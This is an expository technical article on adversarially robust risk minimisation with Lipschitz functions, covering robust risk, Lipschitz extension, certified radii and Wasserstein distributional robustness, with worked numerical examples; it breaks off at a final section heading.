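# Adversarially robust risk minimisation over Lipschitz functions: fit against robustness

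## Perturbed inputs, robust risk and Lipschitz functions

Adversarially robust risk minimisation is a problem in machine learning theory in which a learner must choose a prediction function from sample data, knowing that an adversary may slightly alter every later input. The alteration might be a change to a photograph too faint to see, or a few harmless words added to a spam email. One defence is to choose only among Lipschitz functions, whose outputs change slowly as the input changes. However, such functions cannot always fit the training data closely.

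Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, credits the discovery of adversarial examples in neural networks to two groups working independently in 2013: Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term, and Biggio and colleagues. Attacks on simpler systems are older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by changing a few words.

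### Ordinary and robust risk

A learner receives n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), which are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and returns a function f. Each x is an input and each y its label. The label may be a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, or one of two classes, +1 and −1. The ordinary risk R(f) is the expected loss of f on a fresh draw (x, y). For numbers the loss here is the absolute error, and for classes it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

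R(f) = E |f(x) − y|  (absolute loss)

R(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]  (classification error)

Nobody can compute R(f) without knowing the distribution, so the learner works with the empirical risk, the average loss over the sample:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ|

In classification, R̂(f) is the fraction of examples that f gets wrong. In regression, a function that errs by 0.2 on one of four examples and fits the rest has empirical risk 0.05. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2011) sets up regression in this way. An empirical risk minimiser is a learner that returns the function with the lowest R̂ in some class of functions.

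Now let an adversary move each test input. "Slightly" needs a distance d(x, z) between inputs, and any metric will do: a symmetric distance that vanishes only between identical points and obeys the triangle inequality. Straight-line distance between vectors qualifies. So does the largest change to any single pixel of an image, or the number of edits that turn one string into another. The adversary knows f and y, and may replace x by any point z in the ball of radius ρ around it. The robust risk is the expected loss at the worst such point:

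R_ρ(f) = E [ max of |f(z) − y| over all z with d(x, z) ≤ ρ ]  (absolute loss)

R_ρ(f) = P[ some z with d(x, z) ≤ ρ has f(z) ≠ y ]  (classification error)

The empirical robust risk R̂_ρ(f) averages the same worst cases over the sample. Suppose labels on the real line follow y = 3x exactly and f(x) = 3x. Then R(f) = 0, but an adversary with ρ = 0.1 can shift every prediction by 0.3, so R_ρ(f) = 0.3. Robust risk is never below ordinary risk, because the adversary may leave x unchanged, and the two are equal when ρ = 0.

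A perturbed input can fall outside the region where the data lie. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), which uses squared loss, therefore defines its functions on a larger input space that contains every point within ρ of a possible input. If the data fill [0, 1] and ρ = 0.1, then f must be defined on [−0.1, 1.1].

### Which label counts after the move

The formulas above compare f(z) with y, the label of the unperturbed input. If a target function c gives every point a true label, one could instead compare f(z) with c(z). Gourdeau calls the first kind of robustness "constant-in-the-ball" and the second "exact-in-the-ball".

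Constant-in-the-ball risk and exact-in-the-ball risk differ when inputs lie near a point where the true label changes. Let inputs be uniform on [0, 1], let the true label be +1 above 0.5 and −1 below, and let f match this rule perfectly. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move x = 0.55 to z = 0.48, where f returns −1. This output is wrong relative to the original label, +1, but correct relative to the true label at 0.48. The constant-in-the-ball risk of f is therefore 0.2, the probability of an input between 0.4 and 0.6, while its exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.

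The exact-in-the-ball risk can also be the larger of the two. Suppose the truth is the same, but the only inputs are 0.45 and 0.9, equally likely, and f switches at 0.6. No move of up to 0.1 changes f's answer on either input, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is 0. But f is wrong at 0.52, which the adversary can reach from 0.45, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 1/2.

A harsher case in Gourdeau is the parity function on strings of bits, which labels a string by whether it has an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit flips the label. At ρ = 1 (one flipped bit), the true function therefore has constant-in-the-ball risk 1, while a constant function has risk 1/2 under the uniform distribution, so the true function does not minimise this risk. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend the true-label definition as the default because only it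 guarantees that a successful attack produces a real misclassification.

The original-label definition is practical because it can be evaluated using only the sample. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts it, noting that labels for moved points are usually unavailable. The definition also makes sense when labels are noisy and no target function exists. From here on, robust risk means error against the original label. The choice of definition makes no difference when the true label never changes within distance ρ of an input, a condition that Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". This condition is plausible for photographs of boats and dogs, but less so for handwritten digits, where, as Gourdeau points out, a three easily becomes an eight.

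The same question arises in a milder form in regression. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) assumes that the adversary does not know the noisy label, and measures risk against the underlying regression function. Under absolute loss, the risk measured against the label is larger by at most the average size of the noise, so adding that amount to a bound on the first risk gives a bound on the second.

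### Lipschitz constants, global and local

The Lipschitz constant of a real-valued function f on a metric space is the smallest L such that

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · d(x, z) for all x and z.

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) uses this definition, which requires only distances, not coordinates or derivatives. On the real line, 3x has L = 3. The function x² has L = 2 on [0, 1] but no finite constant on the whole line. The reason for bounding L is that a function with constant L changes by at most Lρ when its input moves by ρ.

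The Lipschitz constant depends on the metric as well as the function, so it means little unless the metric is known. The function that sums the d coordinates of a vector has constant √d under Euclidean distance, but d when distance is the largest change in any coordinate. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, these constants are 28 and 784.

The definition above is global, since one pair of points anywhere in the space can raise L. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs within a chosen region, such as a ball around one input. For a differentiable function on a convex region, it equals the largest gradient norm there. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give 1/4 as the global constant of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), correcting a published value of 1. The slope reaches 1/4 at x = 0, but the local constant between x = 4 and x = 6 is about 0.018. A global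 bound holds at every input, but it can greatly overstate how much an adversary can change the output near a particular one.

Classifiers need one more step. Many of them compute a real-valued score and return its sign. The score f(x) = x − 0.5 has L = 1, but its sign has no finite Lipschitz constant: the points 0.5 − t and 0.5 + t lie 2t apart, their signs differ by 2, and the ratio 1/t grows without limit as t shrinks. (On strings of bits the obstacle disappears, though to no benefit. Distinct strings differ in at least one bit, so every function with values ±1, parity included, has L at most 2, and a bound of 2 rules out nothing.)

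Theorists therefore put the bound on the score and track the margin, the product y·f(x). A score of −0.7 on an example labelled −1 has margin 0.7, and a score of 0.2 on the same example has margin −0.2. Gottlieb and colleagues count an example as correct during training only if its margin is at least 1. Some such threshold is necessary because dividing a score by a thousand divides its Lipschitz constant by the same factor without changing any prediction, so a small L means nothing unless the scale of the score is fixed.

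### Extending a function from the sample

A learner has values only at the sample points, and the adversary can go anywhere. A formula that E. J. McShane published in 1934 bridges the gap. Suppose the values v₁, …, vₙ at the sample points satisfy |vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ L·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair. Then define, for every x in the space,

h(x) = min over i of ( vᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) ).

Geometrically, each data point carries an upward-opening cone of slope L, and h follows the lowest cone. The proof that h is L-Lipschitz and agrees with the data takes three lines:

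1. By the triangle inequality, vᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) ≤ vᵢ + L·d(z, xᵢ) + L·d(x, z) for each i. Minimising both sides over i gives h(x) ≤ h(z) + L·d(x, z), and exchanging x and z gives |h(x) − h(z)| ≤ L·d(x, z).
2. The choice i = j in the minimum gives h(xⱼ) ≤ vⱼ.
3. The condition on the values gives vᵢ + L·d(xⱼ, xᵢ) ≥ vⱼ for every i, so h(xⱼ) ≥ vⱼ.

If the data values are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and L = 2, the formula gives h(0.5) = 1 and h(0.75) = 1.5, so h exceeds both data values at x = 0.75. When labels have a known range, one can clip h to that range without raising the Lipschitz constant, as *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) does for [−1, 1].

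To minimise the empirical ordinary risk among L-Lipschitz functions, a learner only needs to choose n numbers, the function's values at the sample points, that satisfy the pairwise inequalities. The extension formula then gives its values everywhere else. More and colleagues use the same formula to extend a function from the data region to the enlarged one without increasing L.

McShane's extension also yields a classifier. Let D be the smallest distance between a positive and a negative sample point. The labels are then Lipschitz on the sample with constant 2/D. Gottlieb and colleagues, following von Luxburg and Bousquet, mix McShane's extension of the labels with its mirror image, which takes the highest of the downward-opening cones. With equal weights, the sign of the mixture at x is the label of the nearest sample point. The nearest-neighbour rule is therefore the sign of a Lipschitz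 function whose constant depends on how far apart the two classes lie.

### Boundary volume

For classifiers it helps to separate being wrong from being unstable. The boundary volume of f is the probability that a random input lies within ρ of a point to which f gives a different label:

P[ some z with d(x, z) ≤ ρ has f(z) ≠ f(x) ].

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) measure robustness by this quantity in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*. It does not depend on the true labels, so a classifier that answers +1 everywhere has boundary volume 0, however often it is wrong. The classifier that switches at 0.5 has boundary volume 0.2 when inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and ρ = 0.1.

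Robust risk is at most boundary volume plus ordinary classification error. If the adversary succeeds at x, either f was already wrong there, or f was right and gives a different answer at some z in the ball. If noise flips 5% of the labels in the example, the sum is 0.25 but the robust risk is 0.24, because inputs near the boundary that f already gets wrong are counted twice in the sum.

### What a learner may assume and return

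A proper learner must return a member of the class it is learning, here a function with Lipschitz constant at most L, while an improper learner may return any function. The difference is harmless if only average accuracy counts, but it matters a great deal when an adversary can perturb the inputs. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) observe in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* that a predictor can agree with a Lipschitz function on almost all inputs and still be arbitrarily steep on a tiny region.

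Suppose the right answer is 0 everywhere on [0, 1], and a learner returns a function that is 0 except for a triangular spike at 0.5, with height 1 and width one millionth. Its ordinary absolute risk is half a millionth, and a thousand test inputs would almost certainly miss the spike. Its Lipschitz constant is two million. An adversary with ρ = 0.1 can reach the top of the spike from a fifth of all inputs, so the robust risk is about 0.2.

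Agnostic learning does not assume that any function in the class fits the labels perfectly, and it measures the learner's risk against the lowest risk in the class. The robust version in Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the returned function has robust risk at most ε above the lowest robust risk in the class. For functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, write E(L) for the lowest ordinary risk and E_ρ(L) for the lowest robust risk. If every input is equally likely to have label 0 or 1, then E(L) = 1/2 for every L, and an agnostic learner need only have risk at most 1/2 + ε.

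The number of examples this takes depends on the size of the input space. When the space has no coordinates to count, the usual measure of its size is doubling dimension, defined as log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number such that any ball can be covered by λ balls of half its radius. On a line, two half-length intervals cover any interval, so the dimension is 1, and ordinary d-dimensional space has doubling dimension of order d. Data can have a much lower dimension than the space around them, for example when they lie along a gently bending curve in the space of million-pixel images. Gottlieb and colleagues recall that a set of diameter 1 and doubling dimension k holds at most (2/α)ᵏ points at pairwise distance α or more. For α = 0.1, the limit is 400 points when k = 2 and about ten trillion when k = 10.

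Most practitioners pursue robustness by adversarial training, a term that already appears in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For each training image, the procedure searches the ball of radius ρ for a point with high loss, then adjusts the network to do better at that point. Montasser describes the ideal form as robust empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the function in the class with the lowest R̂_ρ. In practice, the search uses a particular attack algorithm that may miss the worst point, so the loss it finds can understate the true R̂_ρ. Lange and colleagues make a similar complaint about the finished classifier, which is protected against the attacks its trainers tried but may still be vulnerable to a new one.

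## How a Lipschitz bound limits the robust risk

Since an adversary can change the output of f by at most Lρ, the increase in risk under absolute loss has the same limit:

R(f) ≤ R_ρ(f) ≤ R(f) + Lρ.

The left-hand inequality is the earlier observation that robust risk is never below ordinary risk. We prove the right-hand inequality by considering one example (x, y) and then averaging over examples.

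1. For any z within ρ of x, the triangle inequality gives |f(z) − y| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |f(z) − f(x)|.
2. The last term is at most L·d(x, z), and so at most Lρ.
3. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at most |f(x) − y| + Lρ. Averaging gives R_ρ(f) ≤ R(f) + Lρ.

These inequalities hold for any distribution, so they also hold for the empirical risks R̂ and R̂_ρ. A function with risk 0.05 and L = 2 has robust risk at most 0.25 when ρ = 0.1, and at most 0.07 when ρ = 0.01.

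*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for other losses. If the loss changes by at most K times any change in the prediction, the robust risk exceeds the ordinary risk by at most KLρ. K is 1 for absolute loss and for the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is often used in place of classification error during training.

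The inequality also limits how much a learner loses by ignoring the adversary. Let f have the lowest ordinary risk, E(L), among functions with Lipschitz constant at most L. Its robust risk is at most E(L) + Lρ, and no function in the class has robust risk below E(L), so f is within Lρ of the best robust risk in the class. A smaller L tightens this bound but can raise E(L). The next section covers this trade-off.

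### Squared loss

For squared loss no single K will do. Raising an error from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, while raising it from 10 to 10.1 adds 2.01. The damage depends on how wrong f already is. Write e for |f(x) − y|. The worst error in the ball is at most e + Lρ, so

R_ρ(f) ≤ E[(e + Lρ)²] = R(f) + 2Lρ·E[e] + L²ρ².

The mean of e is at most the square root of the mean of e², which is √R(f). Substituting this gives

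R_ρ(f) ≤ (√R(f) + Lρ)².

With R(f) = 0.04, L = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is (0.2 + 0.3)² = 0.25. A linear function of slope 3 that errs by exactly 0.2 everywhere has this robust risk. Adding only L²ρ² to the ordinary risk would omit the middle term of the expanded square, 0.12, and give 0.13, which is too low for this function.

### Margins and classification error

Classification error jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses zero, so again no K exists, and the argument has to go through the margin. Suppose y·f(x) > Lρ. Then for every z within ρ of x,

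y·f(z) ≥ y·f(x) − |f(z) − f(x)| ≥ y·f(x) − Lρ > 0,

and the sign of f(z) is still y. The adversary can cause an error only where the margin is Lρ or less:

robust classification error ≤ P[ y·f(x) ≤ Lρ ].

If five examples have margins 1.4, 0.9, 0.6, 0.25 and −0.2, and L = 2, the ordinary error is 1/5. At ρ = 0.2 the threshold Lρ is 0.4, so the example with margin 0.25 could also be misclassified under perturbation, and the robust error is at most 2/5. At ρ = 0.5 the threshold is 1 and the bound rises to 4/5.

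A count of small margins is awkward to minimise because it changes in jumps. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use a standard continuous substitute, the margin loss. It is 1 for negative margins, 0 for margins above a threshold γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It changes at a rate of at most 1/γ, so the robust error is at most the average margin loss plus Lρ/γ. For the five examples, with γ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, this bound is 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85, while counting gives 0.4. The margin loss is useful for training a classifier, but the count is better for assessing it afterwards.

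### The certified radius

The margin argument can also be run for a single input, with the distance left open. The score f keeps its sign at every z closer to x than

|f(x)| / L,

which is the certified radius of x. A score of 0.7 with L = 2 gives a radius of 0.35. The formula does not involve y, so it applies to new inputs whose labels nobody knows. For the same reason, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out, the certificate shows that a prediction is stable and not that it is correct. A classifier that is confidently wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball. The usual summary figure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ρ.

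The certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest point with a different label. People accept this because the exact distance is hard to compute. For networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x), Brau and colleagues recall that deciding exactly whether the label is constant on a ball is NP-complete. Once L is known, computing the certificate takes only one evaluation of the network.

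Let D again be the smallest distance between sample points of opposite classes. The extension of the labels described earlier has Lipschitz constant 2/D and margin 1 at every sample point, so each point is protected up to a radius of D/2. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) states this guarantee. In Euclidean space, no classifier can protect both points of a closest opposite-class pair beyond D/2, because an adversary can move either one to the midpoint.

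With more than two classes, a classifier computes a vector of scores F(x) = (F₁(x), …, F_K(x)) and returns the class with the highest. Let M be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that the label cannot change within a distance of

M / (√2·L),

where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector: the Euclidean length of F(z) − F(x) is at most L·d(x, z). The √2 enters as follows.

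1. Suppose a move of length r lowers the top score by a and raises a rival's by b.
2. The length of the whole change is at most Lr, so a² + b² ≤ L²r².
3. Under that constraint a + b is largest when a = b = Lr/√2, and the sum is then √2·Lr.
4. The rival can catch up only if a + b ≥ M, which requires r ≥ M/(√2·L).

With scores 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1 and L = 1, the gap between the top two scores is 0.8 and the radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. If we knew only that each score separately had Lipschitz constant 1, a perturbation of size r could change both of the top scores by r, and the radius would be 0.4. Brau and colleagues show that when the p-norm measures distances between score vectors, √2 becomes 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This factor is 2 when the distance is the largest absolute change in any score, and 1 when it is the sum of the absolute changes.

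Even the √2 formula can greatly underestimate the robust radius when scores rise and fall together. Let F₁(x) = 10x + 1 and F₂(x) = 10x on the real line. Class 1 has the higher score everywhere, but L = 10√2 and M = 1, so the certified radius is only 0.05. Bounding the difference between two scores directly avoids this problem. If F_c − F_j has Lipschitz constant L_cj, the certified radius is the smallest value of (F_c(x) − F_j(x))/L_cj over the rival classes j. In the example, F₁ − F₂ is constant, so L₁₂ = 0 and the radius is infinite. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) both build on this pairwise form.

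### Where the bound is exact and where it is loose

For linear functions the bound is exact. Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, which has L = 5 under Euclidean distance. Moving any input a distance ρ along (3, 4) or against it changes f by 5ρ, and the adversary picks whichever direction increases the error. So R_ρ(f) = R(f) + Lρ under absolute loss. The certified radius |f(x)|/5 is also the distance from x to the line where f = 0. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, show the same for linear classifiers with many classes, using the pairwise form.

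The certified radius can also be exact for curved boundaries. If the boundary is the unit circle and f(x) = ‖x‖ − 1, then |f(x)| is the distance to the circle and L = 1. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to have this property, called signed distance classifiers. Where a score increases more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

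The Lipschitz bound can far exceed the robust risk when a function is steep only where no data lie. Suppose the sample has ten inputs, five at 0.3 with label −1 and five at 0.7 with label +1. Let the *steep function* be −1 up to 0.45 and +1 from 0.55 onwards, with a straight line of slope 20 in between. It fits every label. An adversary with ρ = 0.1 can move the inputs at 0.3 no higher than 0.4 and those at 0.7 no lower than 0.6. The function is constant over each of these ranges, so the robust risk is 0, but the bound R̂(f) + Lρ is 0 + 20 × 0.1 = 2. The certified radius at each input is 1/20 = 0.05, although the predicted label changes only at 0.5, which is 0.2 from each input.

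A local Lipschitz constant recovers part of the loss. Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, written here for a two-class score, works in three steps:

1. Choose a ball of radius r around x and find the local Lipschitz constant L_r inside it.
2. Take the smaller of |f(x)|/L_r and r. The cap at r is necessary because L_r gives no information about points outside the ball.
3. Repeat for every r and keep the best result.

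At x = 0.3 the steep function is constant within a distance of r = 0.15, so the local certificate is 0.15. Any larger ball includes part of the slope and gives a certificate of only 0.05. The local certificate is three times the global one but still below the true radius of 0.2.

The other remedy is to change the function. Let the *gentle function* be −1 up to 0.3 and +1 from 0.7, with slope 5 in between. It assigns the same labels as the steep function at every point, but its global constant gives a radius of 1/5 = 0.2, which is exact. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) explains the success of Lipschitz certificates in this way. They may be very loose on an arbitrary network, but they are much tighter on networks trained to control the constant, with the certificate included in the loss.

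Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the bound's looseness comes from in a small convolutional image classifier. They compared four distances, each at most as large as the next: the margin divided by a computed upper bound on L, the margin divided by the true global constant, the margin divided by the local constant, and the size of the smallest successful attack. They could only estimate the last three, using the largest gradients they found for the two constants and the DeepFool attack algorithm for the smallest attack.

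| Source of looseness | Ordinary training | Training with the certificate in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of a local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of the smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all the looseness came from bounding L by combining bounds for the separate layers, and very little came from using a global constant. Hein and Andriushchenko had judged the global approach much too rough because their local bounds were up to eight times smaller, but the global figures they compared against were also computed bounds, not true constants. Training with the certificate raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. The median successful attack on the ordinary network had size 0.97, so the guarantee for the network trained with the certificate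 typically covered a perturbation large enough to fool the ordinary one.

Muthukumar and Sulam use a different method to get a smaller Lipschitz constant near x. They delete any ReLU unit that outputs zero throughout a neighbourhood of x, then bound the constant of the remaining network. In their experiments, this local constant was two to three times smaller than the global one.

A converse result confirms that the harm comes from steepness near the data. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, takes half the squared error as the loss and defines the mean local sharpness of f as the average, over random inputs, of the largest squared change in output within distance ρ. The sum R(f) + R_ρ(f) is at least one sixth of this sharpness. At ρ = 0.1 the steep function has sharpness 0 on the ten inputs, despite L = 20, so under this bound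 its robust risk can be 0. The gentle function has sharpness 0.25, so its two risks must add up to at least 0.04, and they actually add up to 0.125.

### What a Lipschitz penalty protects against

Many learners do not fix L in advance but minimise R̂(f) + ρ·Lip(f), where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. Under absolute loss, this sum is an upper bound on R̂_ρ(f), so making it small protects against moves of size ρ. It also protects against much more than these moves, and the extra protection worsens the fit.

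To describe the extra protection, we need a distance between probability distributions. We can picture a distribution as heaps of sand, with more sand where inputs are more likely, and turn one distribution into another by moving sand. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel. Computer scientists sometimes call it the earth mover's distance (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017, *Regularization via Mass Transportation*). W₂ replaces the average with the root mean square, and W∞ replaces it with the longest distance any sand travels. If half the sand lies at 0 and half at 1, moving the second heap to 1.4 gives W₁ = 0.2, W₂ = 0.28 and W∞ = 0.4. To keep labels fixed, we set the distance between points with different labels to infinity.

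An adversary who moves each sample point by at most ρ produces a distribution within W∞ distance ρ of the sample. Conversely, every distribution within that distance can be obtained by moving each point's mass by at most ρ, and no part of that mass has a loss greater than the largest loss in the ball of radius ρ around the point. So R̂_ρ(f) is the largest average loss over the W∞ ball of radius ρ around the sample. Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the true distribution when the loss and f are continuous.

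The average trip is never longer than the longest trip, so the W₁ ball of radius ρ contains the whole W∞ ball. The penalty covers this larger ball. Sand that travels a distance t adds at most Lt to the absolute loss, so an average trip of ρ adds at most Lρ on average:

R̂_ρ(f) ≤ worst average loss over the W₁ ball ≤ R̂(f) + Lρ.

Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness*, prove the left-hand inequality for general losses.

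The W₁ adversary can move the sample points by at most ρ on average, with no separate limit on each point. With n sample points, it can therefore move one of them by nρ and leave the rest unchanged. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, that point moves by 100. If f(x) = 3x and f fits the sample exactly, the error at that point rises by 300 and the average error by 0.3, the same as if every point had moved by 0.1. But the original threat was an adversary who could not move any input further than 0.1. Two 28-by-28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are never more than 28 apart, so moving an image by 100 would push some pixel values outside that range.

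Because of these long trips, the penalty depends on slopes that the real adversary could never reach. The steep and gentle functions show this effect. Both fit the ten examples exactly, so the table gives their full worst absolute loss at ρ = 0.1.

| Limit on the adversary | Steep function | Gentle function |
|---|---|---|
| Every move at most 0.1 (W∞) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Root-mean-square move at most 0.1 (W₂) | 0.32 | 0.5 |
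| Average move at most 0.1 (W₁) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Penalty Lρ, for comparison | 2 | 0.5 |

The W₁ adversary raises the steep function's risk to 0.8 by moving four of the ten points from 0.3 to 0.55. Each move covers a distance of 0.25, so the four moves use up the total budget of 1, and each raises an error from 0 to 2. The steep function does better than the gentle one against the stated threat, but a learner that minimises the penalised risk selects the gentle one.

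This caution is partly useful. If the true distribution lies within W₁ distance ρ of the sample, then R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + Lρ, so the penalty also protects against an unrepresentative sample or a shift in the data after training. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this idea to derive bounds on test loss, but they warn that the sample approaches the true distribution very slowly when inputs have many dimensions.

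In *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe an attacker who may choose a different radius for each input, as long as the radii average at most ρ. A fixed-radius attacker is the special case in which all the radii are equal. The worst-case risk under this attacker never exceeds the W₁ worst case, which is the largest risk over all distributions within W₁ distance ρ of the data distribution. The two are equal when the loss is continuous on a compact set that holds all the data and no single input has positive probability. The last condition matters because W₁ transport can split the probability at one input among several destinations, while the attacker moves each input to only one.

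### When the penalty equals the W₁ worst case

The main theorem in the 2020 paper gives conditions under which the W₁ worst case is exactly the average loss plus ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The inputs must fill a whole vector space, and the loss must be a Lipschitz and (closed) convex function of the input. Convexity matters because the slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. The steepest slope therefore continues to infinity, and an adversary can exploit it by moving a small amount of probability mass a very long way.

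Let f(x) = x, use the hinge loss, and suppose every example has margin 5. Moving examples by at most ρ = 0.1 causes no loss, so R̂_ρ(f) = 0. The W₁ adversary can move one ten-thousandth of the probability mass 1,000 units in the wrong direction, which is an average distance of 0.1. The loss on that mass is 996, which adds 0.0996 to the overall risk. Moving less mass farther brings the increase closer to the penalty Lρ = 0.1. So even where the theorem gives equality, the bound equals the W₁ worst-case risk, and the robust risk can be much lower.

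Linear functions with absolute, hinge or logistic loss satisfy the conditions. The Lipschitz constant of a linear function is a norm of its weight vector, so for these models the Lipschitz penalty is ordinary norm regularisation, which statisticians used long before research on adversarial examples began. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues recover the classical regularised models by letting the cost of moving labels go to infinity. According to them, El Ghaoui and Lebret, who studied least squares with uncertain data, were apparently the first to discover a link between robustness and regularisation.

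The 2018 paper has a version for a finite sample with any number of classes. If the loss is continuous, and convex and Lipschitz in the input for each label, and changing a label costs enough, then minimising the W₁ worst case has the same optimal value as minimising

average loss + ρ × (largest Lipschitz constant of the loss among the labels in the sample).

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its input, and then only the inequality survives. Cranko and colleagues bound the overshoot in their 2020 paper by comparing the loss with its convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies below it. The penalty exceeds the W₁ worst case by at most

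ρ·Lip(loss) − max(0, ρ·Lip(envelope) − average gap between loss and envelope).

The formula's bound on the overshoot is small if the loss is nearly convex. For a bounded loss on the whole line, the convex envelope is flat, so the bound equals the entire penalty and is useless. This happens with the steep function, where the bound is 2 and the actual overshoot is 1.2.

They also tested 100 random classifiers, each a weighted sum of 100 Gaussian bumps centred on images of handwritten digits. The penalised risk was close to the robust risk found by a gradient-based attack, so the total gap was small. This is encouraging, but the bumps were wide (their width was the median distance between images) and the weights were random. Such functions are unlikely to be flat near the data and steep elsewhere, which is when the penalty is most excessive.

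### Concave certificates

Measuring slopes only from the sample points removes part of the excess. Probability mass always starts at a sample point, so the upper bound needs only a constant L′ for which the loss at any z exceeds the loss at any sample point by at most L′ times the distance between them. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves the bound under this weaker condition. For the steep function, L′ is 8, the rise of 2 divided by the distance of 0.25, and L′ρ = 0.8 equals the W₁ worst case.

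Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, goes further and replaces the straight line by a curve:

1. Let Δ(t) be the largest increase in loss that a move of length at most t can cause from any sample point.
2. Let C be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below Δ. Its graph is the shape of a string stretched over the graph of Δ.
3. Sand that travels a distance t adds at most C(t) to the loss. For a concave function, the average of C over all trips is at most C of the average trip.
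4. The W₁ worst case is therefore at most R̂(f) + C(ρ).

The Lipschitz bound follows as a special case, since the line Lt is concave and lies above Δ. For the steep function, Δ is 0 up to t = 0.15 and then rises to 2 at t = 0.25. C rises with slope 8 from the start and also reaches 2 at t = 0.25. Both are constant after that. At ρ = 0.1 the certificate is 0.8, the same as L′ρ. At ρ = 0.5 it is 2, the largest loss possible, while L′ρ is 4 and Lρ is 10.

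Chu also proves a lower bound on the robust risk. From each sample point, the adversary can move a fraction ρ/t of the probability mass a distance t. Choosing t at each point to maximise the resulting loss gives the bound. For the ten examples at ρ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.8, the same as the upper bound. Analogous bounds hold for W₂ and the other Wasserstein distances, and for W∞ the lower bound equals the robust risk.

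The method does not require convexity, derivatives or a finite Lipschitz constant. For example, the loss √|f(x) − y| is infinitely steep where the error is zero, so the Lipschitz bound is infinite. But moving x a distance ρ raises this loss by at most √(Lρ), which is concave in ρ. If Lρ = 0.04, the certificate is at most 0.2.

Under squared loss, however, the W₁ worst case is infinite for any non-constant linear f. The loss grows with the square of the distance moved, while W₁ counts distance only linearly, so the adversary can increase the risk without limit by moving ever smaller amounts of probability mass ever further. The W₂ worst case is finite, because a root-mean-square move of ρ raises the root-mean-square error by at most Lρ, so the earlier bound (√R(f) + Lρ)² holds over the whole W₂ ball. A linear function attains this bound when the adversary moves each input in proportion to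 its existing error.

The exact C is usually too hard to compute for deep networks, so Chu bounds each layer by a concave function and composes the bounds. These bounds can differ between layers that have the same Lipschitz constant. Tanh and ReLU both have constant 1, but when two inputs differ by 4, the outputs of tanh differ by at most 1.93, while those of ReLU can differ by 4. The advantage nearly vanishes for small differences. When the inputs differ by 1, the limit is 0.92 for tanh and 1 for ReLU.

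Chu tested the certificate on a small tanh network that predicted travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 points on the road network. Throughout training, the certificate was well below the Lipschitz bound and steadier than an estimate based on average gradients, which can err in either direction and so is not a true upper bound. But the choice of tanh favours the new method. For linear and ReLU layers, Chu's layer bounds equal the Lipschitz ones, so a network with only those layers gains nothing from the layer-by-layer calculation.

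## The trade-off between fit and smoothness

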